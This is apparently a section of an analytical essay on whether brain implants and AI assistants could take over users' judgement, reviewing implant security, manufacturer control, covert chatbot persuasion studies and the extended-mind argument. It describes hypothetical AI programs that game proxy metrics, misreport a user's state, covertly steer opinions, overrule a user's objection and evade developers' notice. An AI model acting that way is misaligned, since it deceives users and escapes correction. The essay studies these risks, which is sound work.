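An implant that lifted someone's mood whenever they heard one side of an argument would be dangerous because a person or program had chosen that side. Premise 4 of the argument for takeover was that the system's aims can differ from the person's, and premise 5 was that the person could not readily correct it or switch it off. The conflicting aims could come from an outside attacker, the manufacturer, a government or army, or an AI program that no longer does what its user wants. Of these, only manufacturers have a clear record of leaving users worse off, which happened when they ran out of money.

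### Attackers from outside

An outsider would need access to the implant or a device that communicates with it, such as the user's phone or a clinic's computer. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe several kinds of weakness. Some older medical devices treat anyone who can connect as authorised, and many don't encrypt their data. Karageorgos and colleagues (2020) found no encryption in seven implant designs, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink. Their survey is now old, and it appeared in a paper introducing their own encrypted chip. AI adds another weakness, because an attacker can design inputs that a decoder will misread. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *NERVE Attacks*, found weaknesses throughout BCI systems and showed that generative AI lowers the skill needed to exploit them.

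There is no known case of an attacker harming a patient through a brain implant. The FDA has published alerts about security flaws in medical devices since 2013, including pacemakers, insulin pumps and hospital monitors, but none of the alerts names a brain implant. In the cases listed on its *Cybersecurity* page, the agency knows of no injuries, deaths or deliberate targeting of devices in clinical use. In 2018, Pugh and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, hostile control of a deep brain stimulator was hypothetical.

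This record is reassuring, but it could miss some cases. If someone tampered with a stimulator and the patient's tremor came back, her doctors would probably suspect the battery or the disease first. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* also describes long-term monitoring of people with BCIs as incomplete.

Disrupting an implant is much easier than steering the person who has it. An attacker who switched off a stimulator would take away some of the patient's abilities, as happened to the fictional Alex, but would not control what the patient wanted. To do that, the attacker would need to know how stimulating that part of the brain affects that particular patient, which the patient's own doctors have to learn by trial and error.

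Implants need software updates, which makes them harder to protect. Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, want devices to last at least 12 to 15 years and to accept updates without surgery. But an attacker may be able to use the same connection that a company uses to fix flaws. Implants that connect by wire are more difficult to reach, though Cooley's *When thoughts go digital* (2026) notes that they need updates too.

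Schroder and colleagues recommend that an implant check that an update is genuine before installing it, and return to the old version if the update fails. They also recommend separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, and a way for patients to block a login or turn off the wireless connection. Letting patients disconnect is the most direct answer to premise 5, at least for remote interference, but it could cause trouble in an emergency if a doctor needs to adjust an unconscious patient's device.

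Since March 2023, US law has required companies to submit security information when they apply to market a connected medical device. Research trials may get less scrutiny, because most of the ethics boards that review them lack a cybersecurity expert, according to *Mind the gap*. Implants are also connecting to more equipment. In August 2026 the FDA let participants in Paradromics' trial use their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). This gives users more freedom, but the researchers can no longer know exactly what each implant is connected to.

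### The company that made the implant

A manufacturer could turn an implant against its user without breaking in, because it writes the software, chooses what the program optimises and sends out the updates. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that an AI with access to brain signals could learn to nudge people towards choices that benefit someone else, or provoke emotions for commercial gain. This is conjecture, and no company is known to have done it with an implant. But users already depend heavily on the companies that make their implants.

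Second Sight made the Argus II, which gave blind people limited artificial vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. In 2020 the company collapsed financially and left hundreds of patients without support, according to the 2026 MIT essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*. The implants still worked, but nobody would repair broken parts or fix software failures. The epilepsy patients in NeuroVista's trial were in a similar position, because their implant needed the company's own handheld unit for updates, as Sirbu and colleagues point out.

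Neither company meant any harm. Their patients wanted devices that worked for life, but the companies could support the devices only while they had money, which is a mild form of premise 4. Premise 5 was fully true, because a blind person can't write software for an abandoned implant. The patients lost abilities because somebody else controlled the repairs and updates, but nothing took over their judgement.

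A company that can update a stimulator can change what it responds to. A user who refuses the update may find that the old version no longer works with her phone, and she can't easily switch to a competitor because that would mean another operation. The company's control would matter more if the implant made decisions.

The MIT essay proposes that companies deposit their source code and trained models with a public trust, which would release them if the company went bankrupt or stopped supporting the device. Basic functions such as walking, grasping and speaking would also have to run on the device, so that they kept working if a server went down. As a precedent, the essay cites OpenAPS, an open-source insulin delivery system that patients developed. A 2022 randomised trial found it safe and effective.

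Keeping basic functions on the device is a good idea, whatever happens to the company. Releasing the code might help less than the essay suggests. Diabetes is common enough to supply plenty of volunteer programmers, but an implant with 40 users might have none. Software also can't replace a broken part. The trust would also have to guard whatever keys a device uses to recognise genuine updates. If it published the keys along with the code, anyone could write an update that the implant would accept.

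### Governments and armies

A government could order a manufacturer to hand over data or change a device's settings, and an army could own the devices its soldiers use. Known military work is much more modest. The US Air Force is working with the company Neurable on a $1.2 million study of whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness (Sternstein, 2026, *AI-powered military neurotech*). Unlike an implant, the headphones are something a person can take off.

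Schroder and colleagues also mention research by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a 2020 RAND Corporation assessment of possible military uses of BCIs. DARPA called its programme Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, which suggests that the military would rather avoid brain surgery on healthy soldiers. If armies did start to use implants, consent would be a problem, because a soldier with the right to refuse one might still worry that refusing would hurt his career.

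Governments seem unlikely to control people by forcing implants on them. A government would have to hold each person long enough to operate, and one with that much power can already threaten or imprison them. People who already have implants for medical reasons are more exposed, because the government would only have to pressure the company that controls the device. There is no public evidence that any government has done this. Even so, a user whose government could secretly change her device's settings would have lost something before anyone used that power, much like the woman whose implant had a trigger that a company could alter.

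### A program that drifts away from its user

An AI program inside an implant already has all the access it needs to act against the user. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a failure that can occur when a program keeps adjusting its help in response to a user's brain signals or behaviour. The program gets better at achieving a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, but moves away from her lasting goals. A speech implant might shift the meaning of her messages, and with a robotic arm she might gradually have less control over its movement.

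Suppose a woman's speech implant offers "I'm fine" as its first suggestion whenever somebody asks how she is. She is in pain 40% of the times she is asked, but rejecting a suggestion is tiring, so half of those times she lets "I'm fine" go through. The program will therefore log that she accepted the suggestion 80% of the time. If it measures success by how often she accepts, it will rate the suggestion as a good one and may stop offering alternatives. A doctor reading the same log would think she was in pain half as often as she really is.

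The program in this example isn't scheming. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) makes the same point about decoders that read brain signals through the scalp, which are "not strategic agents" but can still optimise the wrong thing. They can also pass a narrow safety test and then perform badly in use. This is a particular problem with programs that keep learning, because the program a patient has after a year may differ from the one that passed the test.

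This kind of drift is plausible, but there is little sign of it in current implants. Clinicians set the rules for most stimulators, and research teams recalibrate decoders against known targets. In the closest case, Casey Harrell's later decoders may have learned from near misses he had marked as correct, but nobody has shown that this changed what he said.

More alarmingly, an AI might pursue its own aims through an implant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes meet their programmed objectives in ways their designers didn't intend. They suggest that a system rewarded for speed or engagement might learn to shift its user's mood. The behaviour they cite comes from AI systems outside the brain, and extending it to implants is conjecture. Such a system would need a stimulator that can change mood, permission to choose its own settings and a way to escape its developers'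 notice.

An AI assistant that acts on decoded commands needs much less. At a 2025 conference, Synchron demonstrated an implant that let a paralysed man control his home, with an AI system that could turn his intentions into complex actions without a separate command for each step. An assistant like that could play the wrong music or, if he gave it access to his bank account, spend his money. This would be a serious failure, but it would not require influencing his brain, and anyone who gives an AI assistant their passwords runs a similar risk.

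### From one patient to millions

Schroder and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which a single breach affects millions of people with the same type of BCI at once. They imagine attackers manipulating neural data, disabling people who run critical infrastructure and harvesting private thoughts. The concern about standardisation is sound, because identical devices share the same flaws, and a faulty update could reach all of them even without an attacker. The rest of the scenario depends on millions of people having implants that can do these things.

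Perhaps 160 people have an implanted BCI, and about 250,000 have deep brain stimulators, most of which run on fixed settings. If the number of people with BCIs doubled every year, it would pass a million in 2039. The need for surgery would slow this growth but might not stop it. A team that operated on two people every working day could treat about 500 a year, so 2,000 teams could implant a million devices annually. That would be a vast expansion, but it would be possible if enough people wanted the operation.

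It is harder to see why so many people would want an implant. US regulators put BCIs in their highest risk class, and Sirbu and colleagues think implants are more likely to treat disease than to improve healthy brains. Nearly everyone with a BCI so far could not move or speak normally, so they had much more to gain than a healthy person who can already type. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses inequality as one of the issues raised by implants for healthy people. No existing implant has been shown to make people much better at their jobs. If one did, their colleagues might feel they had to get one too, and demand could grow quickly.

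Wearable devices are more likely than implants to reach a mass market. In *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation expects millions of people to acquire neurotechnology products in the coming years, but warns that the products can do much less than companies advertise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands that monitor brain activity and respond with sound to help people sleep. These form a closed loop without surgery, and the user can stop them by taking them off.

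An attacker might need only one victim if that person were a head of government with a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, so the number of users can understate the danger. Schroder and colleagues note that prominent people would face more targeted attacks. But disabling a leader is much easier than controlling what one does, and a leader's doctors and colleagues would notice a sudden change.

### Why an AI might not bother with implants

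An AI seeking influence over a large population could get it more cheaply by talking to people than through implants, and it would not have to wait for surgeons or regulators. If an implant cost $50,000, including the operation, and a persuasive conversation with a chatbot cost 10 cents, the AI could hold 500,000 conversations for the price of one implant. It could try different arguments on different people and reuse the arguments that worked. Words can also convey a specific belief, which no electrode can do. And an AI that controlled money, software or weapons could exercise power over people without changing their minds.

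One reply is that the AI would not have to pay for the implants. Patients and insurers would buy them for medical reasons, and whoever later gained control would get access for almost nothing. Similarly, people bought phones to make calls and look things up, and others later found the phones useful for tracking their owners. An implant might also have advantages over conversation, because it could measure a person's reactions directly and change their mood while they judged an argument. Someone who relies on an implant to speak may also be unable to give it up the way they could stop talking to a chatbot.

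This reply gives a good reason to secure implants before they become common. But mass control through implants is still unlikely in the near future, because it would require a large population of people with stimulators far more capable than today's. For anyone worried about AI gaining power over whole societies, implants should be a much smaller concern than the systems people already use. For a patient deciding whether to have an implant, the small number of other users doesn't reduce the risk, which depends on her own device and who controls it.

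### Protecting data and protecting control

Most laws that deal specifically with brain signals were written to protect data. California, for example, classifies neural data as sensitive personal information. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect both brain activity and the information drawn from it, so its law could in principle also cover interference with the brain. But Chile's best-known case so far was about data collection by the headset maker Emotiv, which the Supreme Court ordered in 2023 to delete a former senator's brain data.

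Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such laws can be both too broad and too weak. The law may treat a crude recording from a headband as just as sensitive as a detailed one, even though the crude recording may reveal little that other personal data doesn't. Limiting who may see a person's data also doesn't stop a device with legitimate access to it from influencing them. Privacy still protects control indirectly, because a system that learns to steer someone needs data on how they respond, and restricting that data would make it harder for an outsider to build one.

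They propose giving BCI systems the kind of duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients:

- **Loyalty** would forbid the system to put profit or anyone else's interests above the user's.
- **Care** would require thorough testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own decisions.
- **Confidentiality** would limit who could see the data, and for what purpose.

A second AI, called a guardian model, would help enforce these duties inside the device. If a decoder detected the early signs of a reaching movement, the guardian would let it prepare to respond but stop it from moving the arm until the user consciously intended to reach. The guardian would also check periodically whether the decoder's early predictions matched what the user went on to do. If they didn't, the system would recalibrate and give more weight to deliberate signals.

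Loyalty addresses premise 4 directly, which a privacy law does not. But a guardian trained by the same company on the same data might make the same mistakes as the program it supervises. Loyalty is also hard to define when stimulation has changed what the user wants. Patient X's guardian would have to choose between her original request for relief from depression and her wish, while euphoric, for the stimulation to continue. No one can sue a program or strike it off a register, so the legal duty would have to fall on the company, and it would give users little protection once the company had closed.

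| Measure | Does it protect data? | Does it protect control? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | Yes | In principle | Law |
| California's rule on neural data | Yes | Only indirectly | Law |
| US security rules for medical devices | Yes, from outsiders | Yes, from outsiders | Law |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Adopted, not binding |
| Fiduciary duties | Yes | Yes, while the company exists | Proposal |
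| Depositing code with a trust | No | Yes, after a company fails | Proposal |
| Trial volunteers' guidelines | Yes | Partly, through upkeep and planned removal | Voluntary |

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers mental privacy, freedom of thought and consent, and it warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. Governments would have to pass their own laws to make it binding. The US security rules are already binding, but they are mainly meant to keep intruders out and offer much less protection against an update that the manufacturer is entitled to send. Schroder and colleagues describe implant software as loosely regulated compared with the hardware.

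The volunteers' guidelines are more practical. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed in a diving accident in 2010, had an implant for seven and a half years. He regained movement in his arm, then lost it when an infection forced surgeons to remove the device in 2021. He later founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group for people in implant trials. Its *OUR BCI* (2026), published on 10 November, sets out what members want from researchers.

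The trial participants want their brain recordings to count as their personal information, and to be free to see the recordings and share them with their own doctors, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They also ask researchers to maintain implants for a reasonable period after a trial, give people plenty of time to prepare for removal, and set aside money to support them through it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* lists similar needs, including continued access to the device.

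Some of the guidelines are vague: "a reasonable period" could mean six months or ten years. They also come from a small group and cover research participants, not people who buy an implant from a company. And no one can keep a promise of upkeep once the money runs out. The BCI Pioneers Coalition seems aware of this, since it wants research teams to turn the recommendations into funding commitments where they can, and calls for a binding code that regulators and funders could enforce. Money set aside before the first operation might have kept Rita Leggett's device running after NeuroVista failed, or at least given her longer to prepare for losing it.

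## Dependence on AI tools, and whether the skull makes a difference

Rita Leggett needed time to prepare for losing her implant because she had come to depend on it. People can depend on a machine without surgery, and many already rely on AI to write, find their way and answer questions. Dependence means a person can still choose, but relies on a tool so heavily that they use less judgment, or perform worse, without it. Dependence is easy to confuse with takeover because in both cases a machine does something the person used to do.

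A driver who follows her phone's directions everywhere and gets lost when the battery dies is only dependent on the phone, because she still decides where to go and can ignore the directions whenever she likes. A writer who accepts every phrase his software suggests has stopped using his judgement, and might struggle to say which opinions in his article are his own. The software hasn't overruled him, though, because he could reject any of the phrases. Suppose instead that a man with a speech implant tries to refuse an operation, but the program calculates that he would be better off having it and outputs "yes". If he never authorised this and can't correct it, it is a takeover, even if he has never relied on the program to make decisions and could decide well without it.

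When the driver disagrees with her phone, she turns the wheel and it works out a new route, but when the man with the implant disagrees with his device, he tries again and gets another "yes". The writer is harder to classify because he never disagrees with his software. If relying on it has made him less able to notice a bad suggestion, his freedom to reject one protects him less than it seems to.

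### What people can do once the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed it without warning and compared how the two groups did on the last three problems. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

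| Experiment | People analysed | Solved at the end: had AI / never had it | Skipped at the end: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could do that with the AI's help. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

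How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. The groups had started out about equally good, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less.

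The AI may not have damaged anyone's abilities. The people without it had just practised on a dozen or so problems, unlike those who asked it for answers. Similarly, a passenger learns a route less well than the driver, but that doesn't mean the car harmed her memory. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers tested them immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months.

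Missing practice is still a disadvantage for someone who is trying to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and hadn't finished the task significantly faster. The developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

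In the best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electrode caps to record the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students, as they wrote short essays in three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

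Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues report that these users' connectivity was weaker than that of practised unaided writers but stronger than that of unaided writers in their first session. That is roughly what you would expect from people who had written some essays but done less of the work themselves, though many readers took the weaker connectivity as a sign of lasting harm.

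In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they had corrected for this. For the fourth essay, people returned to a topic they had already written about, and nobody used the same tool as before, so practice could explain part of the change. Stanković and colleagues add that search-engine users could quote from their essays as well as people who had no help, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens thinking.

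Kosmyna was more cautious than most of the headlines. She told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that the study could not show whether habitual use reshapes thinking, and that stronger connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can also indicate inefficiency or overload. The difficulty with quoting is the more convincing result but also the less surprising one, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted.

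After the first session, half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their essays, compared with 16 of the 18 people who had no help. Only six of the search-engine users did, fewer than in the ChatGPT group, even though they could quote what they had written. So a person's claim to have written something is as unreliable here as the claim to have moved a cursor was.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

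The closest evidence on everyday use of AI at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 procedures done without AI by 19 doctors. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats this as a warning sign, not proof. The study only compared two periods, so the patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed.

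A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjusting for differences between patients there was no significant change from before to after.

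The results for experienced doctors are just precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The results for inexperienced doctors are less reassuring, because these doctors were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The present evidence doesn't show whether AI reliably makes doctors worse.

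None of these studies describes a takeover. The students could have written their own sentences, and the doctors could look at any part of the screen they wanted. But the studies measured skill, and a person could keep their skills and still lose control of their opinions.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey afterwards, participants' own views had moved towards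 the assistant's, and most hadn't noticed its bias.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also had more effect than giving people the arguments to read. One explanation is that people tend to adjust their views to match what they have written. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said of an earlier version of the experiment that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023).

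This supports part of Nita Farahany's worry that borrowed words can change the speaker, and the effect didn't require an implant. It is also good evidence for premise 3 of the argument for takeover, that people often can't tell. But the assistant shifted opinions without dictating them, and everyone could have ignored it. The experiments also had people write about the issue on which the assistant was biased, which a company trying to influence its users could not ensure.

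### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok, which drafts replies for one Neuralink volunteer, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about things like baseball. Steering that clumsy is easy to spot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company might achieve with subtler steering.

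The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

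| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range allowing for chance | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

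The figure of 1 percentage point could easily be zero. The more sensitive scale suggests a small effect, but an open conversation had an effect about ten times as large.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity explains only some of the gap. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about rent is also a weak argument. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

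People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it after the study. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics by adding a line to a chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about hidden steering in general. In a second experiment on the same service, people were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. Covert steering therefore did better when the subject was guaranteed to come up, as it was in the experiments with writing assistants. A chatbot that drafted everything someone said through an implant would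 also have a chance to steer them whenever they wanted to talk about the subject. A stimulator could change their mood without waiting for the subject to come up, but it couldn't present an argument about basic income.

Open conversation with AI should worry people more than it usually does. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as good as the canvassers at raising money for charity. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a 21-point shift after an open argument could be legitimate, because someone who changes their mind for a good reason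 has used their judgement.

But people may not inspect an AI's reasons very carefully. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

Experiments in which AI persuades people also don't show that it influences them in ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion having large effects outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. Velez and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that few people choose to have a long argument with a chatbot about politics.

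### The argument that a phone and a chip are equal

If a writing assistant on a laptop can change someone's opinions without their noticing, why should an implant seem so much more sinister? The best-known reason for thinking it shouldn't comes from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

Clark and Chalmers begin with a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. One player rotates the shapes in her head, another presses a button to rotate them on the screen, and a third, in an imagined future, uses a brain implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. They argue that all three are doing much the same thing. If the implant counts as part of the third player's thinking, it seems arbitrary to say that the second player's computer isn't part of hers just because it is outside her skull.

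Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas a woman called Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. It qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and accepted the information when he wrote it down. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings could therefore sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

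Applied to AI, the parity argument runs as follows:

1. What matters about a tool is what it does in a person's thinking and acting, not where it is.
2. A phone and a chip can do the same thing.
3. When they do, we should judge them alike.

Many philosophers reject the claim that Otto's notebook is literally part of his mind, because relying on something isn't the same as being partly made of it. But the parity argument about AI doesn't depend on that claim, only on the first step, that being inside or outside the skull makes no difference in itself. That step is hard to reject, since it would be odd to object to a program in someone's head and approve of an identical one in their pocket.

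The conclusion applies only when the phone and the chip do the same thing. Suppose the driver's phone shows an arrow whenever she should turn left, and an implant could make her left hand tingle instead. Both give her a cue that she can follow or ignore, so they should be judged the same way. But if the implant made her *want* to turn left, which has no equivalent on her phone, she would have no cue to ignore, only a wish that felt like her own.

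### Four possible differences

An implant might act before its user has had time to object, but that depends on its design, not on its being inside the skull. A prosthetic arm would do this if it moved at the first sign of an intention, though an engineer can make an implant wait. A car can also brake before its driver has seen the danger. Speed gives machines power outside the head too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, after coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

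People can also inspect a phone's suggestions, at least in principle, because the words are on the screen. They can show them to a friend, and outside auditors could check whether a chatbot had started giving more political answers. A record of a stimulating implant's current would show when it fired and how strongly, but not how it affected the person's mood. This sets stimulators apart from everything else, including other implants. The output of Casey Harrell's speech implant, for example, is as easy to read as a text message. But being able to inspect something helps only if people do it, and most users of the biased writing assistants did not.

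Implants are generally harder to give up than other AI tools, mainly because the people who have them tend to have fewer alternatives. The driver can leave her phone at home tomorrow, whereas taking out an implant means another operation. An off switch would narrow the gap, though a patient might be unable to use it safely. What the person loses by stopping matters at least as much as how easy it is to stop. Harrell could turn off his implant at any time, but he would lose his fastest way of talking to his family. Someone whose employer requires them to use an AI tool could also find it hard to give up.

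The biggest difference is that an implant can act on the brain directly, while a phone has to go through its user's senses. What she sees and hears gives her something to think about, even if she doesn't think about it very hard. The woman whose stimulator filled her with despair in five seconds had no such information to question, and the current had also changed the mood in which she would have questioned it.

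Even this difference doesn't depend on whether a device is inside the skull. Alcohol also changes judgement directly without being implanted, and an implant that only records brain activity has no more direct access to its user's desires than a phone does. The parity argument therefore works well for implants that only record, but badly for implants that stimulate the brain. A law or an ethics board that treated all implants as one category would be too strict with those that only move a cursor and might be too lenient with those that stimulate the brain to change mood.

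### Are implants a distraction?

Some people conclude that implants distract from a loss of judgement that is already happening. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli reports that critics of Chile's constitutional amendment, including neuroethicists, thought the debate focused too much on implants and on risks that were still largely hypothetical. Cavalli himself thinks protecting the brain is not enough to protect autonomy, because autonomy always depends on a person's surroundings. He argues that feeds and recommendation systems are worse than propaganda in one respect, because they rearrange the options people see without presenting a message that anyone could answer.

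He also describes an experiment in which researchers showed people photographs of faces, asked them to choose the more attractive one, and then handed them one they hadn't picked. Most people didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. It seems, then, that people's judgement can easily be fooled without an electrode in the brain.

This is persuasive as an argument about priorities. Far more people use chatbots and feeds than have implants, so even a small effect on each user could matter more in total. But the evidence does not show that people are already losing their judgement. Liu and colleagues found worse performance after a few minutes of help, the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results, and eight weeks of covert persuasion barely affected anyone. There are also good reasons to regulate stimulators now, while few people have them, and doing so wouldn't stop a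 government from regulating chatbots.

### Would people hand control to an implant?

Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They argue that if people let a chatbot think for them when they could easily refuse, they would surely do the same with an implant that was quicker and always there. Most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment asked mainly for answers. According to Sánchez, even doctors trained in how AI works followed its advice when it was wrong. Most volunteers in the simulated kitchen preferred the robot that did nearly everything for them.

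Yet people don't always defer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about two thirds of the time. Doctors can rely on AI too little as well as too much. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

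It also matters what people are handing over. Someone who gets a chatbot to subtract fractions for a small fee has given up a chore. That doesn't mean they would let an implant decide whom to forgive or how to vote, and hardly anyone would have brain surgery just to avoid arithmetic. The evidence supports the narrower prediction that if an implant can do a tedious task, many users will let it, and some of them will get worse at doing the task without help.

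This dependence could still make a later takeover easier. Suppose the driver has forgotten the streets, and an update starts sending her past shops that pay the map company. She can still turn the wheel, but she no longer knows when she should. Her dependence has weakened her power to correct the machine, which is the subject of premise 5. She can recover some of that power by asking a passenger or trying another app. But a man who can speak only through one company's implant can't try a rival's for an afternoon to see whether it words things differently.

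## Evidence that would tell takeover from help and from dependence

Help, dependence and takeover look much the same while an implant is giving people what they want, and users' own reports of being in control are unreliable. The differences should appear when someone wants something unusual, objects to what the AI is doing, or has to manage without it. A man who can speak only through one company's implant can't easily compare it with a rival's, but researchers could make comparisons for him by changing what the AI does and seeing how that affects his words.

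| | When the goal is unusual | When the person objects | When the AI is off | Errors | Later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | They succeed at least as often as without the AI | The AI gives way | They do about as well as before they had it | Follow much the same pattern as without the AI | "That's what I wanted" |
| Dependence | They succeed if they notice the AI going wrong | The AI gives way, but they object less often | They do worse than before they had it | Lean towards the AI's suggestions, because they catch fewer bad ones | "I chose it, but I couldn't have managed alone" |
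| Takeover | They get the AI's goal instead | The AI carries on, or soon goes back to its own goal | Their choices change, not just their performance | Lean towards whatever the system is trying to achieve | "That wasn't my decision", unless the device has altered their judgement |

These are predictions, not findings, and one device could fit different rows for different tasks. The column on objections comes closest to the definition of takeover, because the person can't correct a takeover. Researchers could test this by asking participants to change their minds halfway through a task. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* says a patient should be able to comprehend, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device is doing, which researchers could use as a checklist.

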